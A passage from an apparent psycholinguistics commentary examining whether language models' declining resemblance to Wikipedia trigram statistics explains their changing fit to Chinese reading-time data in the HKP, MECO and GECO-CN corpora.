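The same fall in trigram resemblance accompanied a large loss of fit in HKP and almost none in GECO-CN. This rules out the simplest n-gram explanation, that surprisal must predict reading times less well once it moves away from n-gram statistics. There is also no general rule that the best fit comes after two billion tokens, since this model's fit to total reading time peaked after about 2.5 billion tokens in HKP, 168 million in MECO and 13.5 billion in GECO-CN.

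N-grams may still play a role in the other two corpora, where resemblance and fit declined together after the peak. But models learn many things during that period, so the decline in resemblance may accompany the loss of fit without causing it.

Zhu and colleagues consider whether the type of text could explain the difference, since GECO-CN is their only story. Text type alone seems unlikely to explain it, because GECO-CN and the English GECO use the same novel, *The Mysterious Affair at Styles*. Michaelov and Levy correlated n-gram resemblance with the raw correlation to reading times in English, and all the results were positive. The equivalent Chinese results, with all model sizes combined, were all negative, ranging from −0.90 to −0.28. Something other than the story must also contribute, such as the language, the readers or the way the researchers measured n-gram resemblance.

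The most obvious weakness in the Chinese test is that the n-gram counts came from Chinese Wikipedia, while the language models were trained on general web text. Average trigram surprisal was 5.3 nats (natural-logarithm units) per character in GECO-CN, compared with 4.3 in HKP and 4.2 in MECO, so Wikipedia counts may be especially poor at predicting the wording of GECO-CN's detective novel. A model's predictions could become less similar to Wikipedia's trigram statistics while still resembling those of its own training text. Counting n-grams in that text, as the English studies of Pythia did, would show whether GECO-CN is really an exception.
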